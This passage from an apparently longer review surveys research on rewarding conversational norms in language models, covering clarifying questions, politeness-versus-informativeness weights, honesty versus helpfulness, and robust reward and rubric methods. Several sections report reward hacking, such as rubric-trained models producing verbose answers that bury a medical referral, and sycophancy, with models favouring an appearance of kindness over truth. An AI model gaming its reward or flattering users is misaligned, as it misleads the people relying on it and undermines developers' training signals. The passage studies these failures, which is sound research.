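Here *f* is a continuation in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user. *R*\* is a measure of task success plus an LLM judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for the amount of text.

One of their examples shows the single-turn problem. A user asks for code that splits a text file into words, without saying how to split it. One response makes several assumptions and provides a program, and the other asks about the user's preferences. A judge that scored only helpfulness preferred the program. A check on the code gave both responses zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. A reward that included the next two or three turns strongly favoured the question.

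Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward. In simulated conversations, its task performance was on average 18.5% higher than that of the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. With one training method, the share of coding tests passed rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. In a study with 201 people writing documents, those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. The reported time savings imply that people using the prompted model took about 6% longer than those using the original. One of them complained that it kept asking the same questions, which supports the worry about impatient users.

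Training also produced more unnecessary questions. On a test of ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a text, the original model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones and CollabLLM on 52.8%. But CollabLLM answered 72.3% of the unambiguous ones directly, down from 90.4% for the original model. If 23% of requests need a question, as Herlihy and colleagues' estimate suggests, the share of requests handled correctly would fall from 73% to 68%. The change would still be worthwhile if missing a necessary question were at least 1.7 times as bad as asking a needless one.

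Judging a message by its effect on later turns is also difficult. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) notes that the benefit of a clarification or of validating someone's feelings may appear only several turns later. A label for the whole conversation then shows that it went well but not which message helped. Simulated users also tend to pursue one fixed goal, while Ramnath and colleagues found that real users often change their intent between turns.

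### Rewarding questions for the answers they make possible

Another line of work rewards questions that help a model find a personalised answer. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) paired everyday requests with invented users. GPT-4 wrote an ideal answer for each pair using the user's full description. The model in training didn't receive the description and had to question a second model that played the user. It held ten short conversations for each pair, and the researchers trained it on the one that made the ideal answer most probable.

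After two rounds of training, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made the model stop answering and only ask questions. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own final answers.

Better questions account for only part of the 72%. When the original model wrote the final answers in both cases, answers based on what the trained model's questions drew out won at most 57% of comparisons. Much of the improvement therefore came from the trained model learning to use what the user had said.

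Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, added a penalty for poor lines of questioning. They trained the model to prefer the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable over the one that made it least probable. The trained model won 83.15% of comparisons with the untrained model, while their version of STaR-GATE won 73.83%. They ran every comparison in both orders, which was necessary because STaR-GATE's win rate was 82% in one order and 66% in the other.

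Both results depend on GPT-4's standard for a good answer, since GPT-4 wrote the ideal answers and judged the final ones. One of the ideal answers in *STaR-GATE* is for an astrophysicist who wants to prepare for a job interview. Her description mentions that she sails and has been receiving mysterious letters, and the answer refers to both, comparing unexpected interview questions to the letters. Grice would call these references irrelevant, but a model that asked about her hobbies and her mail would make this answer more probable and earn a higher reward. The method can therefore teach a model to ask questions that a good adviser wouldn't ask.

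### When a question makes users less careful

Clarifying questions can raise users' satisfaction at the end of a conversation without making the answer correct, which makes satisfaction an unreliable reward. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement.

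People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the responses and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision they had been asked about, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. The responses they received matched the preferences they had just given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of receiving a more personal answer.

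A reward based on satisfaction would therefore favour such questions even when the answers that followed were wrong. CollabLLM's reward guards against this by checking the result, but only for tasks with a reference solution. A satisfaction reward may also penalise admitted uncertainty, even when it is useful. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which users relied less on an assistant's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person. That helps when the answer is wrong, but a user who has to check the answer may give the conversation a lower rating.

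## How preference training weighs informativeness against politeness and truth

The maxims can conflict with one another and with kindness. When someone asks a friend about their bad poem, the friend can give the truth, a compliment or something in between, and each reply trades some of one value for another. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it must weigh these values against each other. If the score is *a* times informativeness plus *b* times kindness, a kinder but vaguer reply scores higher whenever *b* times the gain in kindness exceeds *a* times the loss in informativeness. Developers rarely set the ratio of *a* to *b* themselves, and it instead results from the preference labels and the language model they start with.

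Researchers have mostly estimated the trade-off between informativeness, politeness and truth indirectly, from what language models say after training. This requires a theory of how speakers make such trade-offs, which cognitive scientists had already developed for people.

### A speaker with three goals

The rational speech act approach models conversation as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other. A literal listener takes words at face value, and a simple speaker chooses words by predicting what that listener will conclude. A more sophisticated listener infers from the words what the speaker probably knew and wanted, and a more sophisticated speaker chooses words with that listener in mind. Grice described such inferences informally, and this approach models them with probabilities.

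Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, used the approach to explain why people say vague or false things to be polite. Their speaker chooses an utterance *u*, given the true quality *s* of someone's work, with probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, U(u,s)\big)$$

$$U(u,s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_L(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_L(s \mid u)}[V(s)] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_L(\varphi \mid u) - C(u)$$

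*P*<sub>*L*</sub> is what the sophisticated listener believes after hearing *u*. The first term, informational utility, is highest when the listener can infer the true quality. The second, social utility, is the average value *V* of the quality the listener infers, so it rises with praise whether or not it is deserved. The third, self-presentational utility, is highest when the listener believes the speaker has a particular balance of motives, φ. A φ of 1 means caring only about information, and 0 means caring only about kindness. *C* is the effort of a longer phrase, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. The three weights ω add up to 1.

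Suppose a poem deserves one heart out of five. The online tutorial *Social reasoning about social reasoning* lists measurements of how well people think each phrase fits each rating. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that a literal listener starts with no idea of the poem's quality and that a rating's value is its number of hearts, and we leave out self-presentation and effort.

| Reply | Chance the listener gives to one heart | Informational utility | Social utility (average guess, in hearts) | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
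|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 60% | −0.52 | 1.54 | **−0.1** | 0.7 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 33% | −1.10 | 2.13 | −0.5 | **0.8** |
| "It was amazing" | 0.4% | −5.41 | 4.53 | −3.4 | 0.6 |

For a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 and kindness a weight of 0.2, the best reply is "terrible". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the best reply is "wasn't amazing", which is true but vague. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is "amazing", which is a lie.

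Yoon and colleagues told 202 participants how good a performance was and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both, then had them choose from eight phrases. For the worst performances, speakers with both goals often said "wasn't terrible" or "wasn't bad". These phrases are literally false, and the simplified calculation above never selects them. Self-presentation explains the choice, because the phrases let a listener infer that the speaker cares about both honesty and kindness. Only the version with all three utilities reproduced this preference, and it explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version.

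### Inferring the weights of language models

In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the same scenarios to language models. They told each model the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and had it choose one of the eight phrases. In a separate task, the model judged whether each phrase was literally true of each rating. The researchers then used Bayesian inference to find the values of α, φ and the three weights that best explained each model's choices. They left out the penalty for longer phrases, since picking a longer phrase from a list takes a model no extra effort.

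Murthy and colleagues first tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that didn't, meaning their answers gave a stronger impression of caring about information. But the comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the extra reasoning may not be the cause. When told to make the listener feel good, the models put a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on both information and the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a signature of sycophancy, which some of the LLM judges in earlier tests also favoured.

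A second experiment followed the weights during training. It used two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two methods (DPO and PPO), in all eight combinations. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses in its dataset, then went through one pass of preference optimisation, during which the researchers inferred its weights at regular intervals.

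| What differed | Effect on the inferred weights |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen gave more weight to information and less to self-presentation than Llama. Its social weight was usually lower too. |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information and HH-RLHF to a higher social weight. The social difference was clearest with DPO. |
| Training method | The methods gave similar results except for φ. PPO brought it to about 0.7 in all four combinations. With DPO, it rose almost to 1 for Qwen but stayed lower for Llama. |

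The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The preference data changed each model's weights, but Qwen and Llama ended up with different profiles even when trained on the same data. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the data or the method.

They attribute part of this to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. However, developers had already instruction-tuned both starting models to act as assistants, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may come from that training. The effect of the datasets is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, while people chose the responses in HH-RLHF. The higher social weight could be due to the human annotators, the kinds of request in the data, or both.

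### What the weights imply about the reward

The weights describe how the trained model speaks, which depends on more than the reward. In theory, preference optimisation leads to

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training multiplies the starting odds between any two responses by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards.

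Suppose one model gives a blunt reply 80% of the time and a soft reply 20%, while another does the reverse. Both then train on a reward that halves the odds of the blunt reply. The first model's odds fall from 4 to 2, so it is still blunt 67% of the time. The second model's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, so it is blunt 11% of the time. The first model remains mostly blunt even though the reward favours softness, so the change during training is better evidence about the reward than the final weights are.

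The PPO results need particular care because all four combinations used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both datasets. The shared reward may be why φ settled at a similar value in all four. It also means that differences between the datasets under PPO must come from the prompts or the earlier imitation of chosen responses, not from different learned rewards. The DPO results are better evidence about the labels, since DPO learns directly from the preference pairs, and they show the clearer rise in social weight after training on HH-RLHF.

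The starting model can also influence the reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love".

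To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the difference, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both with that much data. These results show that two reward models can learn from the same human choices and still rank values differently. They don't measure how reward models trade informativeness against politeness, because one-word answers about what is great are very different from feedback on a poem.

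### Does the speaker model fit?

The inferred weights also depend on which goals the theory includes. For participants told to be informative, Yoon and colleagues estimated an informational weight of 0.36 when their model included informational, social and self-presentational utility. The estimate from the same choices rose to 0.77 when they left out social utility and to 0.82 when they left out self-presentational utility instead. A weight of 0.36 is therefore meaningful only within the model that produced it, but comparing language models under one fixed theory can still be informative.

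The theory's formula may not describe small language models well. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used the same eight phrases and measured how well models' choices correlated with people's. The correlation was 0.75 for GPT-4o but only 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models that Murthy and colleagues trained. The formula can still describe a model that differs from people if its weights are unusual. But Murthy and colleagues report checking the formula's predictions against random parameter values only for the commercial models, so its fit to the models they trained is less certain.

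Another limitation is that responses were restricted to eight phrases. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and models reply freely, only 35 of 1,248 responses used a softened negative like "wasn't terrible". The others used compliments, advice, hedges and many other strategies that the formula doesn't cover. Models hedged and used indirect language more than people did, even when the performance was good.

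Human judges nevertheless preferred the models' replies to those written by people in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when the speaker's goal was to be informative. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to favour the models' more cautious style over the way people usually give feedback. But the judges were onlookers, and someone who needs to know whether to rewrite a poem might choose differently.

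Polite speakers may also calculate less than the theory assumes. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* presents a rival model in which speakers combine the usefulness of a phrase with what their community expects. This seems especially relevant to language models, which learn from huge amounts of conventional text. A language model might produce "wasn't terrible" because people often say it, without weighing three goals.

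### Honesty against helpfulness

An earlier study applied the same approach to a conflict between two of Grice's maxims. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, treated honesty as the maxim of quality and helpfulness as the maxim of relation. A statement was helpful if it led the listener to a better decision. Their speaker's utility was

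$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{honest}}$$

The language model played a guide helping tourists choose mushrooms, whose value depended on their colour and pattern. Suppose red adds nothing to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts two points and spots add one. The claim that red is worth one point is false, but it steers a tourist away from blue mushrooms. Truthfully telling the tourist that spots are worth one point does harm if it leads them to choose a spotted blue mushroom.

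Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B both became more truthful and more helpful after training with human feedback. But λ, the weight on helpfulness relative to truthfulness, rose from 0.56 to 0.68 for Llama and fell from 0.55 to 0.50 for Mixtral. Training can therefore improve performance on both norms without settling which norm should take priority when they conflict. The tuned versions had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which may have contributed to the changes.

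In a second test, the models had to either make a given statement or stay silent, which forced a choice between helpfulness and honesty. Both models favoured helpfulness before training with human feedback and were more balanced afterwards. The evidence for Llama 2 is weaker because under the default prompt it often endorsed every statement or none, and the researchers left those answers out of their analysis.

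Letting models reason before choosing a statement often made them less honest. In the tuned version of Mixtral, for example, λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning models favor information over kindness, because helpfulness here means improving a decision, with no one's feelings at stake.

A more honest model can also behave less like people. By default, participants in the original human study were willing to make false statements that helped the listener. GPT-4 Turbo did not make such statements, however helpful they were, and came close to the human pattern only when told to focus on helpfulness.

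### Understanding what speakers mean

A model may handle these conflicts badly because it weighs the norms differently than people do, or because it doesn't understand what a polite or indirect reply conveys. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested understanding in 22 models, including several that they tested after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Each item contained two replies that meant much the same thing. For example, when asked whether they are going to the gym, one speaker admits to having been lazy lately, and another jokes that they never do anything else on a Friday. The model had to explain what each speaker intended and why they might prefer that reply to the other.

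GPT-4.1 compared the explanations from different stages with a reference answer and picked the better one.

| Model | Fine-tuned version beat pretrained version | DPO version beat fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

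Pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters already scored around 6 out of 10, so they acquire much of the ability before any preference training. DPO improved the explanations in every model. Yu and colleagues found that more of the DPO versions' wins came from attention to social roles and politeness.

Better explanations don't show that preference training gives politeness or truth the right weight, because explaining a reply is a different skill from choosing one. In the experiments on grounding acts, DPO made the timing of a model's questions and acknowledgements less human-like.

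Some of the improvement may also be stylistic. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, which people then checked, and preference training could bring a model's style closer to GPT-4o's without improving its understanding of the speaker's intention. Human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's choices (a kappa of 0.56 to 0.73), but they could have favoured the same style. Controlling for the length and format of the explanations would help separate style from understanding, but Yu and colleagues don't report controlling for either.

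## Training reward models on conversational norms

Developers can try to train a reward model to value a particular norm deliberately, instead of relying on ordinary preference labels. Some change the training pairs so that the model can't predict the preferred response without taking the norm into account. Others give each norm its own score, train on a different human signal, or remove a surface proxy that the model could reward instead of the norm.

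### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The two responses in a preference pair normally answer the same prompt, so a reward model can often pick the preferred one without using the prompt. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added responses written for other prompts to the training data, so that the model would have to judge whether a response was relevant to the prompt.

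They treat a choice as having two possible causes. Contextual signal is how well each response serves this particular prompt. An artifact is a surface proxy, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary preference pairs can't separate the two causes when both always favour the same response. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled responses between prompts and labelled the new pairs by rule:

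- If only one response answers the prompt, it wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- If both responses belong to other prompts, they tie, whatever their length or format.

A reward model with a fixed bonus for bold type breaks the second rule, because it favours the bold response under every prompt.

Each of the 700,000 pairs in eight datasets could yield 14 new pairs. An ordinary reward model was run on half of the new pairs, and those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2 were kept. About 1.7 million qualified, roughly a third of those tested. That is a high error rate for pairs in which relevance alone determines the correct answer.

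| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Win rate of the trained language model against GPT-4 | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| The same win rate, adjusted for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Average length of its responses (characters) | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The gain on Chat Hard is the most relevant to conversational norms, because many of its pairs test whether a reward model notices a subtle mismatch with the instruction. The language model trained with RRM mainly gave shorter responses without losing quality, as its unadjusted win rate rose by only 2.2 points. RRM also trained on more than three times as many examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The ties contributed little, since the length-adjusted win rate was still 51.7% without them.

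RRM also has to learn only the easy kind of relevance. A borrowed response usually concerns a different subject, whereas both library answers concern the same library. A model could obey both rules and still favor longer answers by scoring off-topic responses 0 and on-topic responses 1 plus a bonus for length. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their added pairs remove the influence of artifacts, but it doesn't exclude this case. A length bonus that applies only to on-topic answers depends on the prompt, so it counts as contextual signal in their framework.

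Later work tries to build finer contrasts. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), has a language model write altered answers according to a predefined map of which attributes should affect quality. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), RRM makes reward models less sensitive to irrelevant attributes, while Crome makes them more sensitive to the intended ones.

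### Asking people which features mattered

Developers could also ask annotators for their reasons, as Peng, Sun and colleagues did in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024). They also drew conclusions from the features people didn't mention. If someone preferred a mushroom and mentioned only its colour and shape, the researchers inferred that its weight didn't matter to that person. This is close to a Gricean implicature, since a cooperative speaker who gives reasons should give all the important ones.

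The method uses the reasons in two ways. It asks people to compare the two options on each feature as well as overall, and trains on a weighted sum of both losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overall}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

Peng and colleagues found that β = 0.5 worked best. The method also makes new pairs by swapping the features that the annotator didn't mention and keeping the same winner. Suppose an annotator prefers a long, informative answer to a short, uninformative one and says it is because the answer is more informative. Swapping the lengths yields a pair in which a short, informative answer beats a long, uninformative one. A model that rewards only length gets this new pair wrong, so the pair distinguishes length from informativeness, which the original pair couldn't do.

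In simulations with mushrooms that varied in six features, the full method needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward than a method based on overall comparisons. Its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which people described their preferences in their own words and GPT-4 extracted the features.

A study with 36 people gave similar results, but the participants applied scoring rules that the researchers had taught them. Reporting the features in a rule they had just learned is easier than knowing why one answer seems better than another. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone led annotators to miss factual errors they were looking for. Such annotators would leave tone out of their reasons, and researchers using the method would wrongly conclude that tone hadn't affected them.

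Conversation poses two further problems. First, swapping the clarity of two answers without changing anything else is much harder than swapping the colour of two mushrooms, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for text. Second, their reward depends only on the option, because the context only determines which options are available. For the model to learn relevance, its features would have to describe how an answer fits the question.

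### A fixed order of norms for legal answers

When norms conflict, a developer can decide in advance which one takes priority. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, for systems that answer legal questions from retrieved passages. They compared two responses on four properties in order and preferred the response that did better on the first property where the two differed.

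1. **Answering or abstaining.** If the passages contain the answer, a response that attempts it beats one that declines. If they don't, declining wins and the remaining steps don't apply.
2. **Faithfulness.** The passages should support what the response asserts.
3. **Correctness.** The conclusion should match an expert's reference answer.
4. **Completeness.** The response should include the rule, condition or exception that justifies its conclusion.

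The order covers transparency, quality and the first half of quantity, which is giving enough information. Franzone and colleagues left out the second half, conciseness, because they considered it subjective in legal answers. Completeness cannot make up for an unsupported claim. The first step also works like a context test, because removing one passage changes whether the model should abstain.

The researchers began with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question they assembled six sets of ten passages, with the supporting passage included in three of the sets. Four language models wrote answers, and another, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them. Applying the order to the labelled answers produced 1,220 preference pairs. They then trained language models on the pairs with DPO and used the trained models as reward models, scoring each legal answer by the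 average log-probability of its tokens.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using retrieved passages | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs, rewritten to balance length | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General pairs and rewritten legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

Labelling pairs by the right norms achieved very little until the researchers controlled for length. Abstentions are much shorter than answers, so length was correlated with the intended preference. The researchers rewrote refusals and faulty answers to match good answers more closely in length and structure, while keeping the faults. The large gain that followed may partly reflect a model learning to recognise the rewriting, since the benchmark also seems to include rewritten refusals. The test set is also small, with only 156 pairs.

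The skill transferred to some American law. Ministral-8B rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, after initially answering "Yes" almost every time. Two larger Qwen models gained less than three points each, and results on bar-exam questions barely changed. Four LLM judges agreed closely on the labels, but no lawyers checked them. Franzone and colleagues didn't use the reward models to train a system that writes legal answers, so they showed an improvement only in ranking.

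### Separate scores and who sets their weights

Developers can instead score each norm separately and add up the scores. In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness in long answers, then combined the scores using weights they chose themselves. ArmoRM, the 2024 reward model from the politeness experiments, scores many attributes and uses a small network that sets the weights based on the prompt. That network is trained on preference pairs, so its weights again reflect what annotators chose.

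Separate scores make a reward easier to inspect, but fixed weights don't suit norms whose importance varies. Suppose a short answer scores 0.6 for completeness and 0.9 for brevity, and a long one scores 0.9 and 0.4. With equal weights, the short answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. With weights of 0.7 on completeness and 0.3 on brevity, the long one scores higher, 0.75 to 0.69. Equal weights may suit someone rushing for a train, but a patient starting a new medicine needs more weight on completeness, so fixed weights would give one of them the wrong kind of answer.

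Relevance scores that take the question into account reduce the problem, but they can't measure how much a missing detail matters to a particular user. AMULET's juries avoid weights by consulting judges in sequence, and the legal reward models avoid them by using a strict order. Both still apply the same priorities to every user.

### Rubrics that count what is present

Rubrics make the criteria specific to each prompt. A rubric is a checklist with points attached, and an LLM judge decides which items a response satisfies. In the simplest version, with only positive points, the reward is

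$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the response satisfies item *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the item's points. The author of the rubric sets the points, and that author is often another language model.

Rubrics mostly reward added content, although a rubric for a question about closing time could reward giving only the time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, disclaimer or format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check truth or forbid something carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

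Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics using a fairly accurate judge. Three frontier models then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show that training improved some qualities at the expense of others.

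| Property | Nearest norm | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Quantity: say enough | +1.07 |
| Conciseness | Quantity: say no more than needed | −2.91 |
| Relevance | Relation | −1.10 |
| Factual correctness | Quality | −0.85 |

Responses that satisfied more presence items also tended to be longer and make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, since they didn't vary the balance of the rubrics.

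Judges can also credit a response for required content when it only addresses the same broad topic. This error accounted for about a fifth of the cases in a separate analysis of criteria that training judges had wrongly credited. Even a criterion that names a specific point may therefore reward responses that are only loosely relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on adding up the scores for each criterion. Under a weighted sum, a response that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one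 of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

Length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause, since cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the physicians' scores. When the same criteria were grouped, with their wording unchanged, and a group counted only if an answer met every criterion in it, the scores regained about a third of the loss. The proposed method also adds a failure condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, and it scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. Since most of the loss remained, missing penalties of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues describe may matter too.

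The damage also depends on the task, presumably because burying the main point is worse in an emergency than in a casual chat. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two LLM judges both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the rubric-trained model in dialogue and writing.

Subtracting credit for incorrect content can help. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), this gave a higher average on medical tests than yes-or-no scoring (51.5 against 49.3) and the shortest responses of the versions compared. But *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a failure in which answers shrink and omit content because the reward penalizes unsupported content but not missing content. To capture the maxim of quantity, a reward needs to discourage saying too little as well as saying too much.

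Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify another weakness of fixed points, which is that they represent how much a criterion should matter, not how well it distinguishes the responses being compared. They instead estimate overall quality from the pattern of passes and failures, as some exams do with answers to questions of differing difficulty. This raised the average score on their criteria by 1.7 points over an ordinary rubric reward.

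### Learning from Reddit votes

Rewards for whole conversations draw on what happens after a response. Votes on social media are also reactions to a response, and they come from real readers. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. They expected votes to reflect relevance, tone, humour and a sense of what suits the situation.

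A comment counted as rewarding if its karma (net score from votes) was at least 40% of the karma of the comment it answered. The reward model, based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, received the original post, the parent comment and competing replies. Scott and Roberts removed the community's name, the commenters' names and the posting times. The model was right on 70.8% of held-out comments.

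They then used PPO to train two versions of each of six language models on this reward, one with ordinary chat prompts and the other with Reddit threads. The table shows accuracy at recognising humour, where guessing scores about 0.5, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Humour: before / chat / Reddit | Truthfulness: before / chat / Reddit |
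|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.527 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.509 / 0.512 / 0.516 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.489 / 0.500 / 0.500 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.501 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.515 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 |

Humour recognition improved in every model, and Scott and Roberts report that the gains are statistically significant. But the best model reached only 53.5%, so all of them remained close to chance.

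The loss of truthfulness is larger. All six models became less truthful after training on ordinary chat. They saw no Reddit text in that training, so the Reddit data could have affected them only through the reward. Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves conflict with factuality. They describe the decline as consistent across conditions, but in their own figures the three Pythia models became more truthful after training on Reddit threads. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell slightly in every case.

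A second reward model also received the community's name and the posting time. It predicted karma better, with an AUC of 0.772 against 0.750, but the language models trained with it were worse. Falcon-1B scored lower on humour and higher on toxicity and sycophancy than before training. Results for Pythia-1B, the only other model tested, were mixed.

Scott and Roberts attribute this to shortcut learning, in which the model uses the extra information to predict votes without learning anything about good conversation. This explanation is plausible for posting times but less so for a community's name, which indicates the kind of exchange taking place, and Grice's norms depend on the kind of exchange. Ordinary chat has no such labels, so the second reward model may also have performed poorly because its inputs no longer resembled its training data. Under either explanation, predicting human votes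 better did not make the model a better training signal.

KARMA offers only weak evidence of pragmatic skill. Classifying jokes is a very different skill from judging when a joke would be welcome. Scott and Roberts compared the trained models only with the same models before training, which doesn't rule out that PPO with an unrelated reward might have produced similar gains. They also didn't test whether the reward model used the context. Its accuracy may come largely from features of the comment alone, since Movva and colleagues found that embeddings of the response without the post predicted Reddit preferences well.

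### Deleting the features that track formatting

If a trained reward model gives a proxy more weight than a norm, developers can try to remove the proxy. Fein and colleagues used a single direction for each bias, while Shinoda and colleagues froze neurons. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which offers finer control.

One method removes features associated with Markdown from a reward model's internal state. To find them, researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They looked for autoencoder features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version, and chose the ten that best combined a large average difference with low variance. When the reward model scores a new response, the method sets those ten features to zero and rebuilds the internal state without them. It needs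 no retraining and can use autoencoders that others have published.

On the Hard setting of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer looks more polished, the average accuracy of six reward models based on Llama 3.1 rose by 7.3 points to 53.5%. It fell by 1.0 point on Normal and 5.1 points on Easy, so the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may be due to length, which the method didn't target. In a separate test of politeness, adding polite phrases to the worse responses cut one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the same method raised it to 66.0%.

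The choice of features matters. When Sun and colleagues applied the features from one reward model to another, Tulu, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy, because Tulu had gone from favouring polish to penalising it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the deleted features may also have helped Tulu judge clarity and structure. Freezing neurons carries the same risk of impairing those judgements.

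Their main results concern ranking, so they leave open how a language model would behave if it trained on the corrected score.

### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

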